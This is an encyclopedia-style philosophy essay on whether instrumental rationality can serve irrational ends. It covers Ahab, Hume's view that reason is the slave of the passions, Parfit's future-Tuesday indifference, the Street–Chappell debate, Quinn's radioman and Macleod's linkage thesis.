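# Instrumental rationality in the pursuit of irrational ends

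## What is instrumental rationality, and what can be wrong with an end?

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Nearly all philosophers count it as part of practical rationality, the rationality of what people do and intend, and some hold that it is all of practical rationality. Because the definition does not restrict the ends, a person can be highly instrumentally rational in pursuing something absurd, self-destructive or harmful.

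Captain Ahab, in Melville's *Moby Dick* (1851), uses rational means to pursue an irrational end. He commands a whaling ship after a white sperm whale has taken off his leg. In chapter 41 he raves in his hammock on the voyage home, then seems to recover, but his madness has only narrowed to a single object, killing that whale. His intellect is undamaged, and he brings to this end a thousand times the force he ever brought to a reasonable one. He hides his purpose well enough that the people of Nantucket, who want a profitable cruise, let him sail. He partly recognizes his own condition: "all my means are sane, my motive and my object mad."

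The remark assumes that means and objects can be judged separately, and that an object can fail the test even when the means pass it. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. (Ahab's glimpse of his own madness raises a further problem, which borders on self-deception and on akrasia, acting intentionally against one's own judgement about what is best.)

### Means and ends

Suppose a woman decides to give up smoking. Giving up is her end, or goal, and her means are whatever she does to achieve it. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, suggests that she could stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around other smokers. She is instrumentally rational if she takes steps like these, but not if she takes none while still intending to give up.

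The smoker wants to give up because she wants to be healthy, and she wants to be healthy so that she will see her children grow up. Seeing them grow up is a final end, because she wants it for its own sake. Health and giving up smoking are proximate ends, Macleod's term in *Instrumental Rationality and the Instrumental Doctrine* for ends that someone pursues only because they serve a more basic one.

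Where such a chain stops depends on the person. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, follows one from medical treatment to health, from health to finishing a great work of art, and from there to posthumous fame. One artist wants the fame for its own sake, while another wants it only to confound the critics, which adds a link to the chain. Even pleasure can be a proximate end. Parfit imagines a power-hungry politician who lies in the sun enjoying himself because his doctor has warned that his health, and then his career, will fail unless he learns to relax.

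Means usually cause the ends they serve, but they need not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers often count as a means anything that may help to bring the end about. A means can be part of the end, as playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. It can also prevent an obstacle, as when vaccination prevents an illness that might have made a pupil miss the school year. A means may offer only a chance of success.

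Whether an end is proximate or final affects how it can be criticized. A proximate end can be criticized for failing to serve a further end. If giving up smoking did nothing for the woman's health, she would have been mistaken to adopt it as an end, and one could say so without holding any view about what is worth wanting. A final end serves no further end, so if it can be irrational at all, it must be irrational in some other way.

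### Two questions in one

Asking whether it is rational for someone to do something may mean asking whether doing it fits with the person's other attitudes, or whether the person has good reason to do it.

*Structural Rationality* (Kiesewetter and Worsnip) illustrates coherence with someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. These beliefs cannot all be true, so we can tell that something has gone wrong without inspecting the eggs. Intentions and beliefs can also fail to fit together, as when a smoker intends to quit and believes that she will succeed only if she decides to stop buying cigarettes, but does not decide to stop buying them. A coherence requirement is a demand that beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, whatever they are about.

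People often call something irrational without meaning that it is incoherent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip observe in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that someone who calls belief in astrology irrational seems to be judging that there are strong reasons against it. A person who believes in astrology may be perfectly coherent, and so may a gambler who stakes her life savings on a race.

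An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sharply separates the two questions. A madman wants, more than anything and for its own sake, to start a nuclear war, and he intends to start one. He knows that forming the intention to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for starting it, so he forms that intention. He has met every requirement of coherence. His intention fits his belief about the button and his desires taken as a whole, since he wants the war most. He would have been incoherent if he had kept the end and the belief but not formed the intention.

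On a desire-based theory, an agent's reasons for action come from what the agent wants. In the simplest version, which Bernard Williams set out in *Internal and external reasons* as a model he thought too simple, a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of their desires. In a fuller version, agents ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires, taken together, for things they want for their own sake. On that version, the madman ought to press the button.

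Parfit describes a more demanding kind of desire-based theory, on which people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they knew the relevant facts and had deliberated. Such a theory avoids the earlier verdict if the madman's wish would fade once he vividly understood what a nuclear war is like. But nothing in the theory ensures that the wish would fade, and if it didn't, the verdict would be the same.

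On a value-based theory, reasons come from what is worth pursuing, whether or not anyone wants it. A nuclear war is not worth pursuing, so presumably it is false that the madman ought to press the button. On the version Parfit accepts, the madman's desire does not give him even a weak reason to press it, because desires as such never provide reasons. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, describes hybrid views on which reasons can come from both desires and value. Someone who held such a view could say that the madman has a reason to press the button and a vastly stronger reason not to.

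Extreme cases like the madman's are useful because the theories mostly agree in ordinary life. As Parfit points out, most of what people want is in some way worth having. The smoker has a reason to quit smoking under both theories, which differ only on whether that reason lies in her wanting to see her children grow up or in whatever makes seeing it worthwhile. The madman wants something that isn't worth having, so the theories disagree about whether he has a reason to pursue it.

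This case doesn't settle which theory is right. "He ought to press the button" is hard to accept, and value-based theorists can fairly count it against their opponents. A desire-based theorist can reply that the "ought" carries no approval. On this view, the man is wicked and others should stop him, by force if necessary, but he isn't mistaken about his own reasons. Whether that reply is satisfying depends on whether one thinks a person can go wrong in *what* he wants, not just in how he pursues it.

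### Five faults

"Mad", Ahab's word for his object, covers several complaints. An end may rest on a false belief, be impossible to achieve, conflict with the agent's other ends, harm the agent or other people, or simply not be worth wanting. Instrumentalism, the view most strictly opposed to criticising ends, is a useful test of each complaint. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends themselves cannot, except where the extent to which people attain their ends is at stake. This exception allows more criticism of ends than one might expect.

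An end can be bad because it rests on a false belief. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and starts mixing tonic with what she believes is gin, but the bottle contains petrol. Drinking that mixture is a proximate end of hers, and a bad one, since it will not get her what she wants. A strict instrumentalist can consistently say this. It does not follow that the woman is irrational. Her intentions fit her beliefs, and if she had every reason to trust the label, her belief is rational too. Parfit makes the same point about a hotel guest who jumps into a canal because he wrongly believes the building is on fire. It may be rational for the guest to jump, though there is no reason to.

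An end that looks final can also depend on false beliefs. Ahab sees in the whale all the evil in the world, made visible and open to attack. If he came to see it as an animal that had bitten him, the hunt might lose its point. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, report that many who think rationality consists in satisfying one's desires as fully as possible would first "launder" those desires, counting only the ones that would survive if the agent were calm and well informed. But correcting someone's beliefs may leave an indefensible end in place. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Galahad sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he mistakenly believes this will serve his indefensible ends. Once somebody corrects him, he may look for a method that works.

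An end can be faulty because it is impossible to achieve. Nobody could have become King of France in 2023, and anyone who intended to was wasting effort. Some of the whalemen in *Moby Dick* believe that the white whale is immortal. If they were right, Ahab could not have killed it, however skilled a seaman he was. Instrumentalists can recognise this fault too, because time and money spent on an impossible end can't be spent on ends the agent could achieve.

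Wishing for something impossible and aiming at something unlikely can both be mistaken for this fault. It is not an error to wish the dead alive again, only to plan to revive them. As for unlikely aims, suppose someone believes that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car, which she refuses to do, though she sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. It may be wrong for her to *intend* to arrive on time, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality suggests that she may still reasonably have it as a goal.

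An end can be irrational because it **conflicts** with another end the agent cares about more. A man who wants his health more than anything else might form the intention to smoke out of habit, then light a cigarette because he can't smoke otherwise. Lighting it fits his intention to smoke, but that intention conflicts with what he wants most. Wallace and Kiesewetter give a milder example, in which a desire for leisure gets in the way of professional success that the agent cares about more. Instrumentalists can easily accept this kind of criticism because it requires no standard beyond the agent's own ranking of ends.

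For the same reason, the test does not protect against terrible ends. It always favours whatever the agent wants most. If the madman were also mildly fond of his garden, which a nuclear war would burn, the conflict would count against his fondness for the garden.

**Harm.** Parfit describes a smoker who does not care about her more distant future and would still not care after informed deliberation, so she has no conflict of ends to resolve. On a desire-based theory, only her present desires count, so she has no reason to stop, even if she later gets lung cancer and it frustrates many strong desires she will have then. A value-based theorist can say that her future well-being gives her a reason to stop now, whether or not she cares about it. For the strict instrumentalist, harm to the agent counts only when it sets back something she already wants. Harm to other people counts only if the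 agent minds it or if it leads to prison or revenge for her.

A harmful end need not be irrational, even for those who reject instrumentalism, because an end can be worth the harm it causes. A woman who gives a kidney to her brother damages her own body, and hardly anyone would call her end irrational. Harm to others is more contentious, and value-based theorists disagree about it. Parfit mentions one value-based theory on which people have most reason to want whatever is best impartially, with everyone's interests counted. On most others, he says, rationality does not require impartiality, and the well-being of certain people, such as oneself and those one loves, is most worth achieving. Someone who holds a theory of the second kind can allow that a merchant has good reason to pursue a fortune that will ruin a competitor. Calling the merchant's end wrong is a moral criticism, and it shows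 that the end is irrational only if moral reasons bind every rational agent, which needs a separate argument.

One possible objection to an end is that it is worthless. Suppose a man spends his life memorising telephone numbers for its own sake. He knows what he is doing, he succeeds, and it neither interferes with his other ambitions nor harms anybody. If he were doing it to train his memory, one could ask whether it worked. As it is, a strict instrumentalist has nothing to object to. A value-based theorist can say, as most people would, that memorising the numbers isn't worth it.

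Parfit has a harsher case, in which someone knowingly chooses agony tomorrow to avoid mild pain today. For a value-based theorist, the difference between mild pain and agony is itself a strong reason against the choice. A desire-based theorist can appeal only to the agent's present desires, actual or informed, and if none of those desires gives the agent a reason to avoid tomorrow's agony, the agent has none. Parfit thinks this counts heavily against desire-based theories. The instrumentalist can answer that almost everyone does mind tomorrow's agony today, and so has a reason to avoid it on either theory. But on the instrumentalist's view, the person in Parfit's example still has no reason to choose differently. Strict instrumentalists have to accept this, since they deny that a final end can be contrary to reason in itself, a denial that philosophers usually trace to David Hume.

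## Can an end be irrational in itself?

### Hume's argument

The classic argument that no end is irrational in itself comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume was attacking an old view that reason and passion conflict, and that a virtuous person is governed by reason. In the section "Of the influencing motives of the will", he set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions like anger and grief.

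Hume divided reasoning into two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning, such as mathematics, concerns relations between ideas and affects conduct only when it serves some practical purpose. A merchant, for example, adds up what he owes because he wants to know how much to pay. Probable reasoning discovers causes and effects. A man with toothache may use it to learn that pulling the tooth will end the pain, and he may then go to the dentist, but his impulse to go comes from his aversion to the pain. If he were indifferent to both the tooth and the pain, learning that one causes the other would not move him. On this account, reasoning directs impulses but never produces them. Hume added that only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back, so reason can't restrain a passion either. He concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

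Hume's other argument is about truth. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. Passions, he thought, represent nothing. His anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. Since he took contradiction to reason to be a matter of misrepresenting things, he concluded that a passion can't contradict reason. He accepted that it would therefore not be contrary to reason for him to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he himself admits is his lesser good. Hume was denying that reason can settle what people should care about. He wasn't defending selfishness, since his examples include ruining himself for a stranger's comfort.

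Hume allowed two exceptions. People may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when someone is afraid of a burglar in an empty house. They may also do so when the person acting on it misjudges causes and effects, and so chooses means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, Hume insisted, strictly only the judgement is unreasonable. The passion ends when the person recognises the error. Someone may long for a fruit he believes to be delicious, but he stops longing for it once somebody convinces him that it isn't. These exceptions cover the woman about to drink petrol and tonic, but not Ahab if he has all his facts right.

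One weak point is the comparison with being five feet tall. Unlike height, anger is about something, as when a woman is angry with her brother for selling their mother's house. Hume's defenders can give up the comparison without losing much. They can say that a desire has an object but doesn't represent it as already real, and so still can't be false. The madman of the previous section wants a nuclear war, and his desire isn't mistaken just because there isn't one.

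Hume argues that desires can't be contrary to reason because they can't be false. This follows only if falsehood is the only way to be contrary to reason, and a value-based theorist has no reason to accept that. On Parfit's view, a desire is contrary to reason when the facts about its object give the person strong reasons not to want it. Hume's argument doesn't refute this view, because it assumes that reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood.

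### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

The assumption also causes trouble for people on Hume's side. Philosophers usually call the view that instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality "Humean", but scholars dispute whether Hume held it. Suppose a smoker intends to quit and knows that she must decide to stop buying cigarettes, but doesn't decide to. An instrumentalist would call her irrational. Hume's exception for insufficient means doesn't cover her, because it applies to people who are mistaken about causes and effects, and she isn't. He hardly seems to allow that she could exist, since he wrote that people's passions yield to reason "without any opposition" as soon as they see their mistake.

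Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram have argued that Hume was a sceptic about all practical reason. On their reading, reason corrects beliefs, and no action is strictly irrational, not even failing to take means that one knows to be necessary. The "slave" sentence supports the older reading, since it seems to assign reason the job of finding means. But the sceptical reading fits Hume's wording better, because he took care to say that the fault always lies in the judgement.

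If the smoker is irrational, then at least one rational fault isn't a false belief, and an instrumentalist needs a new reason to say that final ends can't have such faults too. *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel, 2011) recounts a related argument from Christine Korsgaard. Anyone who accepts "take the means to your ends, whether you feel like it or not" has accepted a demand that binds people regardless of their desires, and Korsgaard saw no principled way to accept only one such demand. Sobel, who defends a desire-based theory, has two answers. First, having a reason to take the means may be part of having a reason to achieve the end, in which case there is no extra demand. Second, even if there is an extra demand, it serves the agent's concerns whatever they are, which a demand to help people in distress may not do. The second answer gives the instrumentalist a motive for accepting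 this demand and no others, but it doesn't show that doing so is correct.

### Testing desires against the facts

A modest revision of Hume extends his exception for false beliefs. If people can criticise a desire for resting on an error, perhaps they can also criticise one for resting on ignorance or on a failure to take in known facts. The American philosopher Richard Brandt developed this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), with a test he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the times when it could make a difference, without anyone using praise, blame or reward to influence the result. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would fade during this process, and as rational otherwise.

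Unlike Hume's exceptions, a desire that fails Brandt's test need not involve a false belief. Suppose a terrier bit a man when he was four, and he has disliked every dog since. He doesn't think dogs are dangerous, so there is no error to correct. Yet if he repeatedly and vividly attended to what most dogs are like, the dislike might wear off, in which case Brandt would count it as irrational.

Sobel argues that desire-based theorists should care what people would want if they were informed because an informed desire is for its object as it really is, whereas an uninformed one may be for something that exists only in the agent's imagination. Bernard Williams thought that every rational deliberator already has a general interest in getting the facts right, so appealing to informed desires introduces nothing foreign to the agent. Sobel disagrees with this justification because he thinks the standards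 of good deliberation don't depend on what the agent wants.

However one justifies Brandt's test, its result varies from person to person, because it depends on how each person's mind reacts to information. The man who memorises telephone numbers passes, and so does the madman if his wish survives a vivid picture of the war. Desires that seem sane can also fail. A woman who spent long enough looking at photographs of air crashes might lose her wish to fly to her sister's wedding, even though every photograph was accurate and she knew the odds of a crash.

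Appealing to an accurate impression of future pain works better against ordinary imprudence. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century moral philosopher, described future pain as "foreseen but not fore felt", and Sobel agrees that most real people who neglect such pain would stop if they had an accurate impression of what it will be like. He also grants Sidgwick's further point that this wouldn't work for every possible person, and Parfit imagined someone for whom it wouldn't.

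### The man who does not care about Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a hedonist who cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds what is happening to him in the normal way. He would choose an excruciating operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday.

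Parfit blocks the escape routes one at a time. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more. He agrees that it will be he who suffers. He knows that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar that people made up, and he has no superstition about the day. His indifference is a bare fact about him, so neither of Hume's exceptions applies, and Brandt's test passes the indifference if we add that no amount of information would shift it. Yet it seems plainly irrational. Many people care less about pain that is thirty years off than about pain tomorrow, and perhaps they shouldn't, but one can at least see how distance might seem to matter. Nothing about Tuesday could matter in that way. (Nick Bostrom, writing on artificial intelligence, later used the case to point out that such a man needn't be unintelligent, whatever one thinks of his rationality.)

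Michael Smith tried to explain what is wrong with the man without appealing to what is worth caring about. Smith argued that the man's preferences draw an arbitrary distinction, which makes them less coherent and unified than the preferences of someone who minds pain on any day. If good deliberation tends to make desires coherent and unified, it should remove the exception, and a desire-based theorist can make this argument.

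Parfit replied, in a passage Sobel quotes, that a distinction is arbitrary only when nothing about the two things gives anyone a reason to prefer one of them. Calling the man's preference arbitrary means claiming that being less painful is a reason to mind an ordeal less, but falling on a Tuesday is not. These are claims about what is worth caring about, and desire-based theorists deny that there are such truths. The reply looks right, at least against an appeal to unity alone. A runner who minds every pain except the ache of a hard race also has an exception in her preferences, yet nobody thinks her irrational. And someone whose only desire was for as much pain in the world as possible would have highly unified desires.

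### Street's defence

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) claims that the case seems decisive only because people haven't imagined the man in enough detail, and it distinguishes two ways of filling in the detail. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out both and adds a third.

On the reading closest to Parfit's wording, the man is indifferent to agony on a Tuesday only while that Tuesday is still in the future. When Tuesday comes, his preferences change and he bitterly regrets the operation he booked. This makes him something like a series of people in conflict with one another. On Monday he tries to make sure he can't get out of the operation, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it. Other people could also exploit his predictable reversals. Something has certainly gone wrong here, but it may be the conflict, or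 the wrong he does to his Tuesday self by imposing agony on him against his will. The case is therefore a poor test of whether the indifference itself is irrational.

On the other reading that Street considers, the man doesn't care about Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. She imagines a creature called Indy, who has evolved to become detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the searing of hot coals. Indy still feels the sensation, but it doesn't trouble him. His choice of the Tuesday operation now seems sensible rather than irrational.

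Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell when it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. He prefers to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, as anyone might, and those times happen to be Tuesdays. So Chappell proposes a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preference is about Tuesdays as such. If this man wrongly believed that it was Wednesday, pain on a Tuesday would be as agonising to him as pain on any other day.

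Chappell separates the two characters with a choice involving an experience machine, a device that can produce any experience. The first option is intense suffering on Tuesday, with whatever brainwashing is needed to stop the man from detaching himself. This may include making him believe that it is Wednesday. The second option is moderate suffering on Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays picks the first. If Indy does too, he no longer seems reasonable. If he picks the second, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all and is not an example of the indifference that Street set out to defend.

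Chappell's man can be fully coherent. He has the facts right, his preferences never change, and he has no regrets later. He still seems irrational to Chappell, and probably to most readers.

Street calls people whose values are bizarre or repugnant but perfectly consistent "ideally coherent eccentrics", and Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, describes how she handles them. Street holds that a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own values together with the facts. She accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula, who values other people's suffering above everything else, would have most reason to torture people for fun. But she thinks we misjudge such cases because we picture a human being. A real person who valued thinness above her own survival would also value many other things that gave her reason not to starve herself, so she would be making a mistake by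 her own standards. Someone with no such conflicting values would be more like an alien. The rest of us would still have every reason to lock Caligula up, and even reason to tell him that he was wrong, which on Street's view would be false but might influence him.

The same diagnosis may apply to the Tuesday case. An ordinary hedonist minds pain because of how it feels. If that is also why Chappell's man minds pain on Wednesdays, exempting Tuesdays conflicts with his own reason for caring, since Tuesday pain feels the same, and Street can agree that he is making a mistake. To avoid the conflict, we have to suppose that he never cared about pain simply for how it feels, only for how it feels on the other six days. It is hard to know how much to trust our reactions to such a mind. But Chappell's case rules out redescribing the man as someone who doesn't suffer, so Street has to accept that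 a coherent agent can choose far worse suffering solely because of the day it falls on, without making an error. She does, and many philosophers consider this reason enough to reject her theory.

### The argument from agony

Parfit's example of someone who chooses agony tomorrow to avoid mild pain today makes a similar point without relying on an odd attitude to particular days. His agony argument, in *On What Matters* (2011), is that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, desire-based theories can't account for this, and so those theories are false. Sobel notes that it is the only argument against them that Parfit calls "decisive". A more familiar objection is that desire-based theories give some people no reason to be moral. Many desire-based theorists can accept that, but it is much harder to accept that someone has no reason to avoid agony.

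The argument has to be about *future* agony. Parfit holds that what is bad is having a sensation one dislikes, not the sensation itself. Someone in agony now therefore dislikes what he is feeling, and he almost always wants it to stop, so he can have a reason to stop it on a desire-based theory. But nobody can dislike a sensation before having it. A person can know that he will hate what is coming and, even after ideal deliberation, have no desire now to prevent it. If only present desires provide reasons, he has no reason to prevent it.

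Some desire-based theorists accept this. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, counts Street among them, along with others who hold that only current desires give people reasons. Shemmer makes the position seem less strange with the example of a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. He could end up disabled and cursing his younger self, but says he couldn't care less. People disagree about how much his possible future misery should weigh with him now, and Shemmer thinks we let the future count to very different degrees in different cases without finding anyone irrational. That may be true of risks like the mountaineer's, but it is much less plausible for certain agony with nothing gained in return, which is the case Parfit's argument needs.

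Sobel accepts Parfit's first premise and rejects the second. He proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle, according to which someone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. The later reason comes from the person's own attitudes, as a desire-based theory requires, and the principle only extends it to the present. Sobel compares the principle with the demand to take the means to one's ends, which also serves people's concerns without specifying what those concerns should be. Parfit had suggested to him that a requirement of this sort isn't purely formal, because it restricts what people may end up wanting. Sobel answers that everyone already accepts formal requirements that do this, such as transitivity, which requires someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to prefer tea to water. If the principle turned out to be incompatible with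 the label "subjectivism", he would drop the label and keep the view.

This reply also applies to the Tuesday cases. Parfit's original man will mind his pain when Tuesday comes, so he has a reason now to avoid it. Even Chappell's uniform man seems to have such a reason. He has no *desire* to avoid suffering on Tuesdays, but in the machine he will intensely dislike what he feels, and Sobel argues that likings and dislikings can provide reasons just as desires can. Defenders of a desire-based theory like Sobel's can therefore say that the man is making a mistake, which defenders of Street's cannot.

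Shemmer thinks that Sobel's defence of the principle is circular. Sobel says that following it serves the agent's concerns, but the dispute is about whether future concerns are among those to be served now. It doesn't help to add that the future concerns belong to the same person. My birthday ten years from now is mine, but I still have no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines someone who expects to lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money. He currently sees nothing attractive in that life, and it is hard to believe that he must start working towards it. In a talk at the London School of Economics, Eden Lin argued that desire-based theorists can let future desires generate present reasons only by accepting some other implausible commitment.

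The agony argument isn't decisive as it stands, because a recognisably desire-based theory gives the right answer about agony. But that theory relies on a principle that is doubtful outside the cases it was designed for.

Chappell thinks Parfit's argument is too ambitious. In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), he finds the agony argument fairly persuasive but notes that it would also count against nihilists, who think there are no reasons at all, including reasons to avoid agony. He prefers to attack what desire-based theories positively imply. His example is Bob, who is wondering whether to torture a puppy. If torturing it would best satisfy Bob's desires, a desire-based theory implies that he *ought* to, and one needn't believe in any particular reasons to find that incredible. Sobel's transfer principle helps the desire-based theorist here only if Bob will regret the torture. Otherwise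 the theorist can only reply, as in the madman's case, that this "ought" expresses no approval.

### The man who turns on radios

All these arguments leave open whether wanting something gives a person any reason to pursue it. Warren Quinn raised that question by imagining a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't do this in order to hear anything, and his state consists only of the disposition. Quinn couldn't see how it gave the man even a weak reason to turn on a radio, even when he had no reason not to. The disposition might explain the act causally, Quinn wrote, but "it does not make the act sensible".

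In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss add details to the case to show that the behaviour is not a reflex. Their "radioman" goes into a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stays out if he believes someone has wired them with explosives. He acts intentionally, based on his beliefs and his other desires. On a common view in the philosophy of mind, a desire is just a state that combines with beliefs to produce action in this way. If that view is right, radioman wants the radios on, and the simplest desire-based theory implies that he has a reason to turn them on.

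A desire-based theorist could insist that the man does have a reason to turn on the radio, but one so weak that it sounds silly to mention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers argue similarly about means. They say that talk of a reason to cure one's hunger by killing oneself sounds odd only because so much outweighs that reason. But when the radio is within reach and the man has nothing else to do, nothing outweighs turning it on, and he still seems to have no reason to do it.

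Smithies and Weiss give a more promising response by denying that radioman has a desire. Really wanting something, they argue, involves a disposition to feel attracted to the prospect of it, or averse to the prospect of its not happening, and it is these feelings that provide reasons. Radioman feels neither. If he asked himself why he was turning on radios, he could find nothing to recommend it, and they hold that people have a reason only if reflection could make it rational for them to believe they have it. (They are concerned with what it makes sense to do given the information one has, so unknown facts about the radios don't count.) If the thought of every radio in the house being on gave him pleasure, he would have a reason to turn them on, though perhaps a weak one.

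Hume could say much the same, because he traced desire and aversion to the prospect of pleasure or pain, and radioman's disposition has no connection with either. This reply doesn't fit his view perfectly, since he also recognised "calm" passions, such as kindness to children, which people hardly feel and know mainly by their effects.

Quinn's case therefore refutes only a crude desire-based theory, on which any disposition to act gives the agent a reason. Adding a requirement of feeling excludes radioman but not the madman, who presumably thrills at the thought of his war. Smithies and Weiss would have to allow him some reason to start it, though other reasons could defeat that reason. Quinn himself thought that a desire makes an action sensible only when the agent sees something good in what he wants, which radioman does not. People can be wrong about what is good, so if Quinn is right,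 a final end can involve the kind of error that Hume thought no passion could contain.

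## Is it rational to take effective means to an irrational end?

Ahab, who called his means sane and his object mad, got a ship for his hunt by deceiving the people of Nantucket. On what Macleod calls the instrumental doctrine, an action is rational if it is an effective and economical way of achieving something the agent in fact aims at, so deceiving them was rational. Macleod rejects this doctrine and defends the linkage thesis, the claim that a means is rational only if the end it serves is rational. If he is right and hunting the whale was mad, deceiving Nantucket in order to hunt it was mad too.

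### Macleod's arguments

Macleod begins with proximate ends, which even instrumentalists can criticise. Suppose a man is learning Latin only because he wants a job in Brazil, and he has never checked which language Brazilians speak. Learning Latin is an irrational end for him, since it won't help him get the job. He buys the best Latin grammar in the shop. Macleod would find it paradoxical to call the purchase rational while admitting that it made no sense for the man to be learning Latin. An instrumentalist who agrees has conceded that, at least for proximate ends, taking effective means is rational only if the end is rational too. Macleod then asks why final ends should be different. He thinks that without a good answer, we should presume that the linkage thesis holds for every end.

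Instrumentalists do seem to have an answer. They can say that buying the grammar was a mistake because it was an ineffective means to what the man ultimately wanted, a job in Brazil. They don't need to treat the irrationality of learning Latin as a separate fault in the purchase. A means that achieves a final end can't fail in this way, because a final end serves nothing further. Ahab's deception wasn't a mistake of this kind, since it did help him towards what he ultimately wanted.

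Macleod's other general argument compares practical reasoning with an ordinary syllogism. Suppose a woman reasons that every customer of a failed bank will get their money back, that she is a customer, and that she will therefore get her money back. If she has no grounds for the first premise, she has no grounds for the conclusion, however sincerely she believes the premise. In a practical syllogism, the major premise states the agent's aim, the minor premise identifies an action that would achieve it, and the conclusion is the action. Macleod argues that if the aim has no rational basis, the action has none either, even if the agent really has the aim.

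The comparison is a good one, but the other side can use it too. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The bank's customer reasons validly. If she had accepted both premises but denied the conclusion, she would have made another mistake besides trusting the bank. Sobel uses this distinction to defend instrumental rationality in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005). He suggests that failing to take the means to one's ends is like reasoning invalidly, whereas having worthless ends is like starting from a false premise. He adds that people agree more readily about what follows from a given aim than about which aims are worth having. On this view, Ahab started from a bad end but reasoned correctly about how to get a ship.

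Whether the linkage thesis is true therefore depends partly on what "rational" means. For Macleod, an action is rational roughly when good reasons support it. In that sense the thesis is plausible to anyone who thinks that some ends are not worth pursuing. If nothing favours killing the whale, the fact that a lie would help to kill it doesn't favour the lie. Something else might still favour the lie, just as a murderer who takes up running to escape the police still has his health as a reason to run. So the thesis has to be about the support that a means gets from the end in question. If being rational means being coherent, the thesis is false, because an agent's plans can fit an irrational end perfectly.

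Macleod thinks some examples show how little the instrumental doctrine has to do with rationality. A sadistic dentist uses his skill to torture his patients, and a serial killer schemes for years to avoid capture. Instrumentalists have to call these methods rational if they work, but Macleod finds it hard to believe that they are. He also points out that people almost always adopt their ends for what they take to be good reasons. He thinks it would be strange if the quality of those reasons made no difference to whether what they then do is rational.

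The examples are less decisive than they seem. A detective who expects the killer to wear gloves and avoid cameras is assuming that the killer is rational in some sense, and will catch him sooner if he isn't. People may be reluctant to call the killer's methods rational mainly because the word sounds like praise.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that everybody accepts instrumental rationality and that philosophers disagree only about what, if anything, to add to it. Macleod replies that adding a theory of rational goals can change the account of rational means. The most natural way to combine the two, Macleod thinks, is to say that a strategy is rational partly *because* its goal is. A philosopher who says this no longer shares the instrumentalist's account of means, since instrumentalists judge strategies on efficiency alone. Macleod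 finds a hint of this view in Nozick, who wrote that he did not doubt the legitimacy of instrumental rationality, "at least in the case of instrumental rationality directed toward rational goals".

But we don't have to combine the two accounts in Macleod's way. We can judge a killer's planning separately from his purpose, just as a teacher can mark an essay separately for its argument and for the truth of its claims. Macleod also accepts that his approach has a drawback. If nobody could defend an account of rational ends, we couldn't justifiably call *any* decision rational, even a decision to treat an infected wound with antibiotics. He thinks this worry is exaggerated, because we need only ask whether people have good reasons for their ends, and we can often answer that.

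### The ruler and his rival

Suppose that Nozick is right and everyone accepts some instrumental requirement. It is surprisingly hard to state one that doesn't sometimes require murder. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The obvious way to state the requirement is the "narrow-scope" one:

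> If you intend an end, and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you ought to intend that means.

The ruler meets both conditions, so it follows that he ought to intend to kill his rival. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, because merely deciding to stay in power seems to make it true that he ought to intend murder. Way points out that the same problem arises when the means are crazy rather than wicked.

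On the view Raz (2005) defends in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, the ruler's goal does not give him even a weak, easily defeated reason to kill. Raz holds that a man who makes it his goal to kill an innocent person does not thereby gain any reason to buy poison. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, his reply to critics later that year, he explains that murder was only a vivid example of a more general puzzle. A person's intention is just a fact about the world. The fact that a tree leans north gives Raz no reason to go north, and he cannot see why the fact that he intends to go there should.

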